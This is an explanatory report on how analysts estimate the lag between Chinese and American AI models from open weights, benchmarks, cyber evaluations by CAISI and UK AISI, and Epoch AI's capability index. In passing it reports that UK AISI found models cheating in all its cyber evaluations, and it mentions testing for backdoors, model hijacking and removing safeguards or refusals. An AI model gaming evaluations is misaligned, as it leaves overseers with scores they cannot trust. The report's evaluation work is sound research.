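# Using Public Model Releases and Benchmarks to Assess Rival AI Programs

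## What rival AI programs show in public

Governments, research institutes and companies estimate the strength of foreign AI programs largely from what those programs release or leave on the public record. This is a form of open-source intelligence, which means intelligence drawn from publicly available material. The term is unrelated to open-source software. Nearly all the published work concerns the United States and China, and most of it tries to estimate how many months Chinese developers trail the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date.

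An AI developer that wants users has to let outsiders use its product, whereas a secret weapons program can hide its product until it is tested or discovered. The United States learned of the first Soviet atomic bomb, in 1949, from radioactive debris that an aircraft collected after the explosion. The Chinese company Z.ai released its AI model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and a month later the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had tested it on simulated cyberattacks and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AI developers still decide what to release and when, so outsiders see only part of their programs.

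### The public record

The most useful item in the record is an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers it learned from its training data) anyone can download and run. UK AISI worries about such releases because a developer cannot recall the copies or keep its safeguards in place. That permanence helps analysts, who can repeat a test a year later, with better tools, on exactly the same model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service, if at all. An analyst who buys access can see the model's answers, but the developer can change or withdraw the model between tests. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, was at first available only as a service, with its weights promised for the end of July 2026, and UK AISI postponed its own tests until the weights came out.

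A test result depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, settings and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) for each simulated attack. But it did no special tuning for the open-weight models, and it thinks it probably understated their capabilities slightly.

Developers and outside testers also publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers who report their own models' scores choose which tests to show. Scores can also mislead because of contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or close copies of them in the training data, so some testers use held-out benchmarks and keep the tasks or answers private. Leaderboards rank many models on the same tests, and a model's rank can fall as better ones are released. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking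 company, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, but newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Many developers release a model with a technical report on its design and training, and their researchers write papers. An analyst can sometimes use these to work out the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

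The remaining sources cover a program's resources more than its products. Job advertisements show which skills a laboratory is short of. Records of chip purchases and rentals give a rough upper limit on what it can train. Publicly traded companies report their revenue and spending, and ministries and military units issue procurement notices describing what they want to buy.

Observers can easily read too much into this second group. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in the newsletter ChinaTalk that Americans keep mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for usable capability. Electricity is one of her examples. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power does not help a developer that lacks advanced chips.

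### Four things an analyst may want to know

The capability of a rival's best released model is the easiest thing to measure. Its best internal model may be months ahead, since developers test models before releasing them and sometimes hold one back. Benchmarks don't measure the chips, money, people and methods that determine the rival's capacity to build the next model. They also don't show how much the rival's state and military use AI, since an army can deploy a mediocre model widely or leave an excellent one unused.

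| Evidence | Best released model | Best internal model | Capacity to build the next one | Use by state and military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Direct: anyone can test it | Minimum only | Indirect: size and design | Very weak: users can run copies unseen |
| Paid access | Direct, while the service lasts | Minimum only | Weak | Very weak |
| Leaderboards | Fairly direct, if the tests are sound | Minimum only | Weak: the trend over several releases | None |
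| Technical reports | Fairly direct, but self-reported | Weak: hints of work in progress | Indirect: methods and training compute | Very weak |
| Papers | Indirect | Weak: methods, often with a delay | Indirect: research strength | Indirect: military co-authors and topics |
| Job advertisements | None | Weak | Indirect: plans and shortages | Indirect, when a state body is hiring |
| Chip purchases | None | Weak | Fairly direct, if the count is complete | Weak, unless the buyer is a state body |
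| Company filings | Weak | Very weak | Fairly direct: money available | Indirect: state customers |
| Procurement notices | None | None | Indirect: state-funded computing | Fairly direct for intentions, weaker for use |

"Minimum only" means that a release proves its developer had at least that much capability on the release date, but the developer may have had more.

American policy divides the questions among agencies in a similar way. The Trump administration issued America's AI Action Plan in July 2025 (reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan directs the Defense Department, working with the Director of National Intelligence, to compare how far American and rival national security establishments have adopted AI. It also directs the intelligence agencies and several other offices to collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects that may matter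 for national security. Agencies can't complete either task just by examining a downloaded model.

The word "lag" needs the same care. The public lag is the time between one side's release of a model at some capability level and the other side's release of an equal. The release delay is the time between a developer having a capability internally and releasing a model that has it. The internal lag is the time between the two sides first having the capability internally. They fit together as follows:

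internal lag = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

If both sides wait equally long before release, the lag between their public models matches the lag between their internal ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to a public lag of about seven months. The two months are the author's personal estimate, and release delays are harder to observe than the public lag.

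### Who does the measuring

In the United States, the main public evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025, according to a hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directs CAISI to lead assessments of the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. CAISI is also to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' models. A month later, the Action Plan also directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish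 the results where appropriate.

The centre has since changed its name again. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. NIST's current page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the task of assessing adversary systems in almost the same words as before. The centre's published assessments of Chinese models carry the older name, CAISI.

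Those assessments are test reports on particular models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies. The best American model won on almost every benchmark, and its largest leads were in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI also measured how easily attackers could hijack the models, how often the models repeated misleading official Chinese narratives, and how fast downloads had grown. In a later assessment, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to an earlier American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. The time between the two models' release dates gives a lag.

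Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results with the words "American AI dominates", and CAISI's mandate includes helping to secure American dominance of international AI standards, so a careful reader will want a second measurement. One exists for GLM-5.2's cyber skills. CAISI rated the model level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and UK AISI found the same match on its short cyber tasks. On UK AISI's long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5, but UK AISI gives that comparison less weight because it ran fewer of those tests. The agreement is reassuring, though the two institutes are partners and evaluated Kimi K3 jointly, as The Decoder reported.

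CAISI has much more access to American AI programs than to Chinese ones. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements with American developers, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its published work on Chinese developers concerns models they have released. Its knowledge of American programs is also incomplete. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, writes that companies keep much of what they know about frontier capabilities secret for competitive reasons, and that the government lacks the expert staff to make up for this.

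UK AISI publishes a broad survey, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, as well as studies such as its cyber study. Its lag estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of who made them. At present this comparison is a rough proxy for the gap between China and the United States, because the open-weight models UK AISI judged strongest at cyber were Chinese. If an American company released the best open-weight model, the gap UK AISI measures could shrink without any change in China.

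Outside government, the research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability scale fitted to scores on many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers, so models that took different tests can be compared. Epoch AI also produces the estimate of the US–China lag that ChinaTalk's author calls the most thorough. Artificial Analysis publishes its Intelligence Index, which combines a range of benchmarks and follows new releases closely. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November 2026, notes that the index recently changed its method and that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added tests. Differences between scores from before and after the change would therefore reflect the new method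 as well as progress in the models.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studies technology competition mostly through public and Chinese-language documents, so its work is more useful for judging capacity and military use than for ranking models.

### What policymakers do with the answer

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and both supporters and critics of these export controls cite the gap between American and Chinese models. After DeepSeek's R1 model surprised the markets in early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek was probably China's most capable developer and that its releases made the controls more important. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that in October 2026 Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence also saw a narrow gap but drew nearly the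 opposite lesson, that Chinese progress could weaken the effect of the restrictions. The size of the gap cannot settle this disagreement without an estimate of how large it would have been without the controls, which no leaderboard measures.

They also need to know which benchmark and date a reported gap comes from. Lea's 3% gap came from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. About a month later, Tom's Hardware reported Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Anthropic's best model and 47 for the leading Chinese one. A new Anthropic release and the change of method explain part of the difference, but a minister would get a very different picture depending on which comparison they saw. Tom's Hardware also cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed its releases after Washington tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. If that is right, the controls reduced the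 company's capacity before the effect appeared in any benchmark.

UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed systems can use it to fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available to everyone without the same safeguards. The public lag is the right one to use for this purpose, since most attackers can download only what a developer has released.

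The biggest proposal that depends on the estimate came in September 2026, when Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on AI companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. In the passage Qian quotes, he says that democracies can slow only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian states, above all China. Beyond that point, he argues, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. With a nine-month lead, for example, a slowdown that set American companies back ten months would be too long. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his means, including chip restrictions and measures against unauthorised distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. His company competes with the developers he wants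 to restrict, which is a reason to check his figures but does not refute his argument. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that President Trump cites the same lead as a reason not to slow at all.

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the required lead depends more on fear of losing a race than on any measurement. ChinaTalk's article on a slowdown instead disputes how much of the lead a slowdown would use up. Chinese laboratories gain from following close behind American ones, through distillation and by adopting methods that others have already proved. Suppose following gives them six months of progress. If American laboratories then held each new model back for six more months, Chinese laboratories would go without six months of new models to learn from, and the lead might hardly change. On this view, a slowdown uses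 up less of the lead than Amodei's budget implies. How much less depends on how much Chinese laboratories gain from following, which is much harder to estimate than the lag itself.

Holding models back would also distort the measurement. If American developers kept training at full speed but released every model six months later, China's lag in public releases would at first shrink by six months, while its lag in internal models would stay the same. An analyst who dated models only by their release would wrongly report that China was catching up.

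## Testing a rival's released model

CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models in much the same way each time, and it describes its set-up in enough detail for others to copy. It published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* on 17 July 2026, a month after Z.ai released the model. Most of the procedure in that report guards against blaming the model for a low score that the tester caused.

### Setting up the test

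An evaluator should choose the benchmarks before seeing any results. Otherwise it can keep adding tests until the foreign model looks as weak or as strong as the evaluator's sponsor wants. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, CAISI (2026) committed to its whole suite in advance. The choice of tests made a large difference, as V4 looked level with American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but with one about eight months old on CAISI's suite, which included private tests.

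The suite still changes between reports. By July CAISI had dropped an abstract-reasoning benchmark and added one on writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Anyone comparing V4 with GLM-5.2 should therefore use only the tests that CAISI ran on both.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It did not use Z.ai's service or companies that host open-weight models for a fee, and it warns that those services might give different results. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and found that they varied by 4.8 points on a general quality score and 9.5 points on a mathematics benchmark. In CAISI's mathematics results, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 were never much more than two points apart, so a poor host could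 have reversed their order.

CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2's weights, called FP8, instead of the 16-bit original because Z.ai seems to serve FP8 to its users. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some precision.

The effects of compression are hard to predict. *HindsightBench* (2026), which tests whether models use knowledge of later events in decisions set at an earlier date, ran one Chinese model, Qwen3.6-27B, at 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit precision. The 4-bit and 8-bit versions gave much the same results, but the 16-bit version differed on one of three measures. Earlier research that *HindsightBench* cites found that compression can leave a model's average accuracy unchanged while changing many of its individual answers. An evaluator should report which version it ran and check whether compression has degraded the model,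 instead of assuming that 8 bits are enough.

CAISI also used Z.ai's recommended settings, including those for the randomness of the answers, the length of text the model can take in, and the amount of reasoning it does before answering. For mathematics, it added a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. The prompt contains no mathematical help, yet GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 on two of the three mathematics benchmarks, but a drop of even 5% would have put it behind on all three.

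To check for remaining faults, CAISI repeated two tests whose results Z.ai had published, one on graduate-level science and one on competition mathematics. It reproduced both scores, which makes a serious error in the set-up unlikely and suggests that compression did little harm. For DeepSeek V4, it had repeated only the science test. But these are all short question-and-answer tests, so they would not reveal a fault that appears only when a model uses tools for a long time.

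Evaluators can look for that kind of fault in the transcripts, which record every step a model took. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts for refusals, tool problems and other signs of a bad run. Transcripts can also reveal scores that are too high. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

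### Equal budgets, tools and safeguards

For tasks that need many steps, CAISI gave every model the same tools and the same simple agent, a program that lets the model think, use a tool, read the result and repeat. It also limited how much text each model could process. The limit was 1 million "weighted tokens" per task on two of the harder benchmarks and 500,000 on a third, with weights as follows:

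weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

The small weight on total input matters because an agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step. Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens and reads 500,000 new ones, but the repeated history brings its total input to 20 million. Its weighted total is 300,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 815,000, which is within the limit of 1 million. That limit therefore allows far more than 1 million ordinary tokens, and readers can't directly compare it with UK AISI's limit of 100 million total tokens for a simulated attack.

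Equal token budgets also don't guarantee equal amounts of text or equal costs. Models cut text into tokens in different ways, and a developer may change its method, as SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* notes Anthropic did with version 4.7 of its model. Prices differ much more. A 100-million-token attack cost UK AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6. Using the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed sum of money could therefore run DeepSeek's model about seventy times as long as Opus 4.6, a difference that a test with equal token budgets doesn't measure.

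CAISI says that its scores on one well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, agent and token limit. If this set-up lowers every model's score equally, it has little effect on comparisons within a CAISI report. But comparing CAISI's score for a Chinese model with an American company's score for its own model is misleading.

American companies also put filters on their models that block some requests, such as those for help with hacking. A blocked request would count as a failed task, so for the capability tests CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with these system-level safeguards switched off. GLM-5.2 ran without added filters, as it would for anyone who downloaded it. CAISI did not remove each model's trained tendency to refuse, but this probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's scores,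 since it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks in a separate check. Switching off the American filters makes the comparison of capability fairer, but the resulting gap may be larger than the one between the products that ordinary users can get.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were out

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) assessed the hosted version of Kimi K3 while UK AISI waited for the model's weights before running its usual cyber tests. They published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's release. They ran only a selection of cyber tests, citing the specifics of the model's hosting set-up.

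One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models try to exploit 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and earn partial credit for progress. The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The American ExploitBench average in the table comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
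|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a complete run doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

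UK AISI and CAISI give K3's overall cyber rating a wider confidence interval than other models' because the rating is based on ExploitBench alone. Luck affects a score more when a test has fewer tasks. If a model passed 32% of 41 tasks graded only pass or fail, the standard error would be √(0.32 × 0.68 / 41), or about 7 percentage points, and the 95% interval would be roughly 18% to 46%. With ten times as many tasks, the interval would be about 27% to 37%. ExploitBench scores vary less than this because the benchmark gives partial credit.

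But all 41 tasks also involve breaking the same piece of software. A model could be much better or worse at other kinds of hacking, and more tasks of the same kind wouldn't show it. The network attack helps address this, because it tests different skills and the models rank in the same order on it. With only ten runs, though, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

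Exact scores should also be treated with caution because they can differ between assessments of the same model. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24.4% in the joint assessment published six days later, although its weights had not changed. CAISI gave the first figure a standard error of 0.9 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The American figure rose far more, from 57.2% for Mythos Preview, the best scorer in CAISI's report, to an average of 76.2% for the leading models in the joint assessment. The institutes don't name those models, and newer ones may account for much of the rise. Some detail of the set-up probably changed as well, so it is safest to compare scores from the same assessment.

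Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Evaluators could then have repeated the tests on their own servers and run the missing ones. As of 26 October, UK AISI's list of publications included no such follow-up.

### The objection that foreign models are under-elicited

Critics argue that evaluations like these make foreign models look weaker than they are. In a Hacker News thread opened by enraged_camel, one commenter pointed out that testers can skew the result by overlooking more faults in some models' runs than in others', and suggested that a Chinese-led evaluation might reach the opposite conclusion. Such bias could be unintentional. CAISI has carried out dozens of evaluations with American developers, so its staff have presumably had more practice getting good results from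 American models.

The evaluators accept part of the objection. UK AISI, for example, wrote that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" open-weight models. It gave no measurement to support "slightly", and the size of the error depends on how much the particular handicaps affect the results.

Token limits can greatly affect a model's score. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the institute's shorter cyber tasks needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them, and no model finished the simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million. If a model's score is still rising when it reaches the token limit, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

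Larger token budgets wouldn't necessarily help Chinese models catch up. UK AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. With 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, one recent model could reliably complete cyber tasks that take a person about four hours, up from about 40 minutes. Larger budgets could therefore increase the lead of the newest American models. When the institute compared open and closed models with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, it matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to older American models. It found the same matches when it repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks.

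K3 uses many tokens per step, so it might have got further in the network tests with more than 100 million tokens, but the institutes published no results beyond that point. Better elicitation is still unlikely to close the whole gap with the American models. If the 25% gain on software tasks is read generously as 25 percentage points, the same gain on ExploitBench would take K3 from 32% to 57%. The American models averaged 76%, and they would probably improve too. Smaller differences are less reliable, because a modest improvement in the set-up could change which older American model GLM-5.2 matches.

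Unfamiliar tools are harder to allow for. A developer may train its model to work with one kind of agent, and the model may then do badly with another. By the time they tested open and closed models together in 2025, UK AISI and its partners had learned from earlier exercises that small changes in method can greatly affect results. When GLM-5.2 stopped making progress at step 11 of the network attack, UK AISI could not tell from that alone whether the model lacked cyber capability in the narrow sense, meaning the hacking skill for the next step, or had trouble carrying out a long plan.

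Evaluators usually reply that they treat every model alike. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind UK AISI's work on token limits, allowed every model 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and up to 999 submitted answers. When a run became long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary, early enough to suit the model with the shortest memory. Although such help may benefit weaker models most, every model gets it.

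Equal treatment works well for ranking models, but it is less suited to a government that wants to know the most a rival could get out of its own model. The rival's engineers know how they trained the model and can spend months adjusting the tools around it. To estimate what they could achieve, an evaluator would have to tune its set-up for each model separately, put similar effort into each, and report the best results.

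Faulty hosting is the easiest part of the objection to answer when the weights are available, because evaluators can run the model themselves and reproduce published scores, as CAISI did. Those who have to rely on a host can at least check it. *Forty Questions* (2026) asked 104 hosted versions of 14 open models 96 questions, four times each, and compared the answers with known profiles and with answers from other hosts of the same model. The audit cost $7.20. A mismatch doesn't prove that the host damaged the model, because harmless differences in how the host formats prompts or splits text into tokens can also cause one (*DiFR*, 2025).

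### What paid access leaves out

These checks need a reference for comparison. *DiFR* compares a host's output with that of a chosen reference version of the model, which an analyst can run only with the weights. If the developer is the only host, the analyst can't compare hosts either. An analyst who pays for access to a closed model therefore has to trust that the service is running the version it advertises.

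Paid access also makes failures harder to interpret. A closed model may fail a cyber task because it lacks the skill, or because a filter stopped it, and outsiders can't switch the filter off. With an open-weight model, analysts can try to remove even the trained refusals, although CAISI chose not to test such versions. Analysts can also train the model further on the tasks that interest them, to see what a determined user could get it to do.

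Running a model privately sends no data back to its developer, as UK AISI notes. But every question put to a paid service passes through the developer's computers, so a private benchmark used this way loses some of its secrecy. Developers of closed models can also monitor and ban users, and someone running a long series of hacking tests looks much like an attacker.

One advantage of paid access is that evaluators can test the product customers use, running as the developer intended. That may make it better than a private copy for studying safeguards or everyday usefulness.

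Chinese analysts must study the leading American closed models mostly this way. They can buy answers, but they see less and less of the reasoning behind them. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic began leaving out a model's reasoning by default while still charging for it, though users could ask to see it. By November 2026, American developers were increasingly obscuring their models' reasoning to prevent distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

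CAISI and UK AISI can test American models with the outer safeguards switched off, but there's no public sign that Chinese analysts have a similar arrangement. If Chinese analysts ran ExploitBench on the public versions, the safeguards would probably lower the American models' scores, and the analysts might report a much smaller gap in cyber capability than CAISI and UK AISI did.

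## Converting benchmark scores into a lag in months

When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it found that the model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition. On a set of hacking challenges, V4 scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. The gap was zero or 39 percentage points, depending on the test, and neither figure shows how many months DeepSeek was behind.

### Why percentages alone don't give a lag

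Much of the difference between two models' scores comes from how hard the tasks are. Even models with very different abilities will both score near 100% on a test that is easy for both and near zero on one that is impossible for both, so only tasks between those extremes separate them.

A percentage point also reflects a bigger improvement near the top of the scale than in the middle, if improvement is measured in odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A model that improves from 50% to 56% raises its odds from 1 to about 1.3, while one that improves from 90% to 96% raises them from 9 to 24. V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% on CAISI's graduate-level science questions, so their six-point gap was large.

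To convert a percentage gap between benchmark scores into time, an analyst has to know how quickly earlier models improved on the same test. Without that rate, the 3% gap on LiveBench that Robert Lea reports might take two weeks to close or a year, and so might the 2.7% gap that Stanford University reports between American and Chinese models.

With that history, analysts can estimate a lag from even one benchmark. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test that used 60 photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and Epoch AI put open-weight models about seven months behind closed ones. That lag covers only one kind of visual reasoning, so for an overall estimate analysts have to combine tests of very different difficulty. CAISI and Epoch AI both use item response theory to do this.

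### The one-parameter model

Suppose that one number, A, describes a model's ability, that another, D, describes a task's difficulty, and that the odds of success are A divided by D. A model with twice the ability then has twice the odds on every task. If p is the chance of success,

p / (1 − p) = A / D

Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. With θ = ln A and δ = ln D,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

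Solving for p gives the formula that CAISI uses:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)) = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Statisticians call this the one-parameter version because it describes each task only by its difficulty.

If two models attempt the same task, their log odds of success are θ₁ − δ and θ₂ − δ, which differ by θ₁ − θ₂. This difference doesn't depend on the task's difficulty, δ, so a given gap in ability means the same ratio of odds on an easy task as on a hard one. The gap in percentage points does vary with difficulty.

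Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit its record of how models did on each task. For its May chart, that record covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Tasks that strong models fail get high difficulties, and models that solve those tasks get high abilities. CAISI doesn't have to run every model on the same tests, as long as the tests overlap. For example, it ran V4 on only some of the hacking challenges and used the fitted statistical model to estimate V4's 32% score from those results.

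Only differences in ability are meaningful in such a fit, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty does not change the predictions. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 1,000 on CAISI's scale is not 25% better than one that scores 800.

The formula also assumes that all the tasks measure a single ability, which is not quite true. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 has a much higher overall score than V4, so the formula gives it a better chance on every task. Yet V4 beat it on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks and one of its two science benchmarks. Some of those margins are only a point or two and may be luck, but on one mathematics test V4 scored 97% to Opus 4.6's 92%. An overall lag therefore averages fields in which V4 is far behind with others in which it is barely behind.

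That average depends on the weights. CAISI weights its five fields equally, then weights the benchmarks within each field equally. Across the nine benchmarks in its V4 results, each of the three mathematics tests therefore counts for one-fifteenth of the total, while the only cyber test and the only abstract-reasoning test count for one-fifth each. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on the cyber test and 33 on the abstract-reasoning test, two of its three largest gaps. CAISI has a good reason for its choice, since otherwise the field with the most benchmarks would count the most. But weighting all nine benchmarks equally would probably give a smaller gap.

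### CAISI's scale

CAISI reports abilities in points, like the Elo ratings of chess players. CAISI sets the scale so that 400 points mean a tenfold difference in odds:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

In May, CAISI gave V4 a score of 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 ± 28. The difference is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds on any given task. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 14, which is a success rate of 14/15, or about 93%. The same ratio produces a smaller difference in percentage points on very easy tasks:

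| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The "± 28" is a 95% confidence interval. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference is 460 ± 40 points, and the ratio of odds is between about 11 and 18. This range allows for luck in the results, but not for the possibility that different benchmarks would have given a different answer.

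Calculating odds from a benchmark's total score tends to understate the gap in ability, because a benchmark mixes tasks of many difficulties. Suppose GPT-5.5 and V4 both solve an easy third of a benchmark and fail a hard third, and that on the rest GPT-5.5 succeeds 93% of the time and V4 50%. GPT-5.5 has 14 times V4's odds on the tasks that separate the two models, but the total scores would be 64% and 50%, which imply less than twice the odds. This is why the published scores on the hacking challenges, 71% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for V4, imply only about five times the odds rather than 14.

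### From points to months

The 460 points are a vertical gap, the difference between the two sides' best scores at one time. The lag is the horizontal gap. To measure it, an analyst finds the date when the leader's released models first reached the follower's score. CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so it reported a lag of about eight months.

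The vertical gap can also give a rough lag if the leader's pace is known:

lag = vertical gap / leader's progress per month

If GPT-5 belongs at about 800 points, American developers took eight and a half months to go from 800 to GPT-5.5's 1260, a gain of about 54 points a month. At that pace, a 28-point error in V4's score changes the estimated lag by only about two weeks.

The uneven timing of releases adds much more uncertainty. Each side's best score stays flat until that side releases a better model, then jumps. If a follower's score is just below one of the leader's jumps, the lag is counted from an earlier release than if it is just above, which can change the estimate by several months.

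The lag also depends on when it is measured. Suppose a Chinese developer matches an American model after five months and no Chinese developer improves on that result for another four. The lag grows by a day every day, from five months to nine, and averages seven over the period. CAISI and UK AISI compare particular models by their release dates, which measures the lag soon after the follower has caught up. An average over all days also includes the wait for the follower's next improvement, so it will usually be longer, all else being equal.

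### How Epoch AI builds its index and averages the lag

Epoch AI fits its Capabilities Index (ECI) to whole benchmark scores rather than to single tasks. A model normally needs scores on at least four of the included benchmarks to get a rating. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. An ECI point therefore has no fixed meaning in odds, unlike a point on CAISI's scale, and a gap is easiest to understand by comparing it with the gap between two known models. For example, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are eight points apart.

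To measure the leader's pace, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the scores of the 17 models that set a new best between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15.5 points a year afterwards (90% interval 13 to 18). The bent line did better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of Epoch AI's resampled datasets, depending on the statistical criterion. The date of the bend is uncertain by more than a year, but this matters little for recent lags.

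Epoch AI calculates a daily lag between China and the United States. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag is the number of days since that date. Between 2023 and late 2025 it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The lag was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

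Epoch AI also wrote then that no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, but several are above it in the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026. The earliest of these, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, came out in January 2026.

Analysts should avoid mixing scores from different editions of the index. o3 scored 144.2 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and 147.3 in the May 2026 table. At 15 points a year, that revision equals more than two months of progress.

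### Why 8 points can mean four months or six

Epoch AI's May estimate compares open-weight models with closed ones. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best model overall. At 15 points a year, gaining 8 points should take 6.4 months, but Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months.

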